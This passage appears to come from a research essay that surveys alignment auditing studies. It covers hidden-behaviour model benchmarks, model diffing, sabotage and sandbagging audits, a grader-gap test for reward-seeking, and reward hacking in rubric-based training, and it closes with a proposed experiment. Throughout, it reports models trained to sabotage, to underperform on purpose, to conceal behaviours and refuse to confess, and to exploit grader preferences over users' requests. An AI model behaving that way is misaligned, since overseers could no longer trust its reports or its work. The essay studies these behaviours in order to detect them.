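People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that replayed the game with chat, interpretability and data-search tools. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and often failed because it had fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on a new model.

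*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest successor, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to teach the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

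The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue outside the chat format. Success also varied widely with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

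The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy.

None of the tools compared a model with an earlier version of itself, but Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, their methods found the harmful advice. One method also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

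A Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female was a harder case. The methods detected shorter, less detailed answers and occasional broken output, but not the assumption. Those losses were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but they gave no clue to its purpose. The assumption never appeared in the sampled answers, so better analysis of the same answers wouldn't have helped.

Averaging many measurements can also hide a fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in which a researcher working with an AI auditor correctly classified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found clear evidence against the other two by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores.

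Unusual but harmless behaviour can mislead auditors too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. It classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The opposing team had given the harmless models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

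The measurements depend on the auditor. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, changed the background material they gave to AI auditors without changing the target models. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related test. A summary of that test, without the records, was enough to produce most of the general increase. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same auditor, instructions and background material for both models.

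### A rewarded habit or the pursuit of reward

The public copy of the auditing-game model had learned to pursue what it believed reward models liked. Another model might show the same quirks only because training had strengthened them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in July 2026, describes a test that separates the two cases. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. For example, when a user asked one late training checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

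The researchers didn't want to rely on prompts like that, because a model may not accept a prompt's claims. Instead, they trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as papers and news articles, written as if certain claims were true. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation, depending on the version of the test.

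The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions. If the copy whose grader favors them uses them 75% of the time and the other copy 35%, the gap is 40 points. If a model had a fixed habit of writing them 90% of the time, both copies would do so and the gap would be zero.

Setting the grader against another authority rules out the more innocent explanation that the model writes list comprehensions to be helpful. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might assume that users wanted list comprehensions too.

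The team tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap generally grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This mattered much less for the early checkpoint.

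The researchers checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. Its average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three versions of the same model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please.

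The unmodified model had a gap of 33, so a positive gap alone doesn't show that the training under investigation caused it. An auditor needs the earlier checkpoint for comparison. The test measures how strongly a model responds to beliefs about its grader, not what the real grader favoured. The result still matters for inferring a reward, because when the grader gap is large, new behaviour may reflect what the model believes about graders and may never have earned reward in training.

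### The experiment still to be done

No study appears to have predicted a hidden fault in a reward by combining losses of calibration, variety and knowledge. The closest to the set-up such a test needs is CHERRL, a training environment that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge model scores each answer for quality, and a second adds half a point if the answer has a planted feature, such as praise for itself. Researchers can therefore track quality and the planted preference separately.

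The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and on health questions, with four planted preferences for each. The model learned to exploit the planted preference in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, the reward was just as faulty, but the model didn't learn to exploit it during the run, probably because it seldom produced the preferred feature. When the exploitation started fits the covariance rule fairly well. Self-praise tended to accompany worse answers early in training, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Particular words were roughly uncorrelated with answer quality, and the model took around 100 steps to exploit them.

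The benchmark results for the models trained on instruction following show how hard a diagnosis from losses could be.

| Training | Following instructions | Open-ended requests | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted preference | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Prefers particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Prefers self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Prefers a particular format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

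The planted preferences for words and for format led to exactly the same score on following instructions. Their scores on open-ended requests differed, so using both measures might distinguish faults that one measure can't. But the reward with no planted preference also lowered the open-ended score, by more than the preference for words did. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so some of the differences may be noise.

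The team also built an AI detector that read the training logs without knowing about the planted preferences. Its best version estimated when exploitation began in all six runs, missing the reference ranges by only 11 steps in total. However, it had access to the model's answers and their reward scores from throughout training, which an outsider wouldn't have. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the test didn't measure the detector's false alarm rate.

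A direct test of whether a model's losses reveal its reward's faults would start with one SFT checkpoint and train copies of it under seven conditions, one for each fault in the first table and one with no known fault. Ten random seeds per condition would make 70 runs, which is many, but the planted-price experiment used 54 on a small model. The researchers would measure each copy's calibration and the variety among its good answers, and check question by question which facts it had lost. They would compare the copies both after equal numbers of training steps and at equal KL divergence from the starting checkpoint.

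Researchers would use some of the runs to estimate how probable each change is under each condition. An investigator who saw only the measured changes would then give a probability for each of the seven conditions for every remaining run. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Some of the test runs should use a different model family, because Murthy and colleagues' results suggest that the starting model can matter more than the preference data.

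The most important comparison is with simpler methods. A second investigator would see only the length and formatting of the answers. A third would have samples from before and after training and would use them to reconstruct the reward, as *IR3* did. If the investigator with the three losses did no better than the second, the losses would have added little, even if the success rate were far above 14%.
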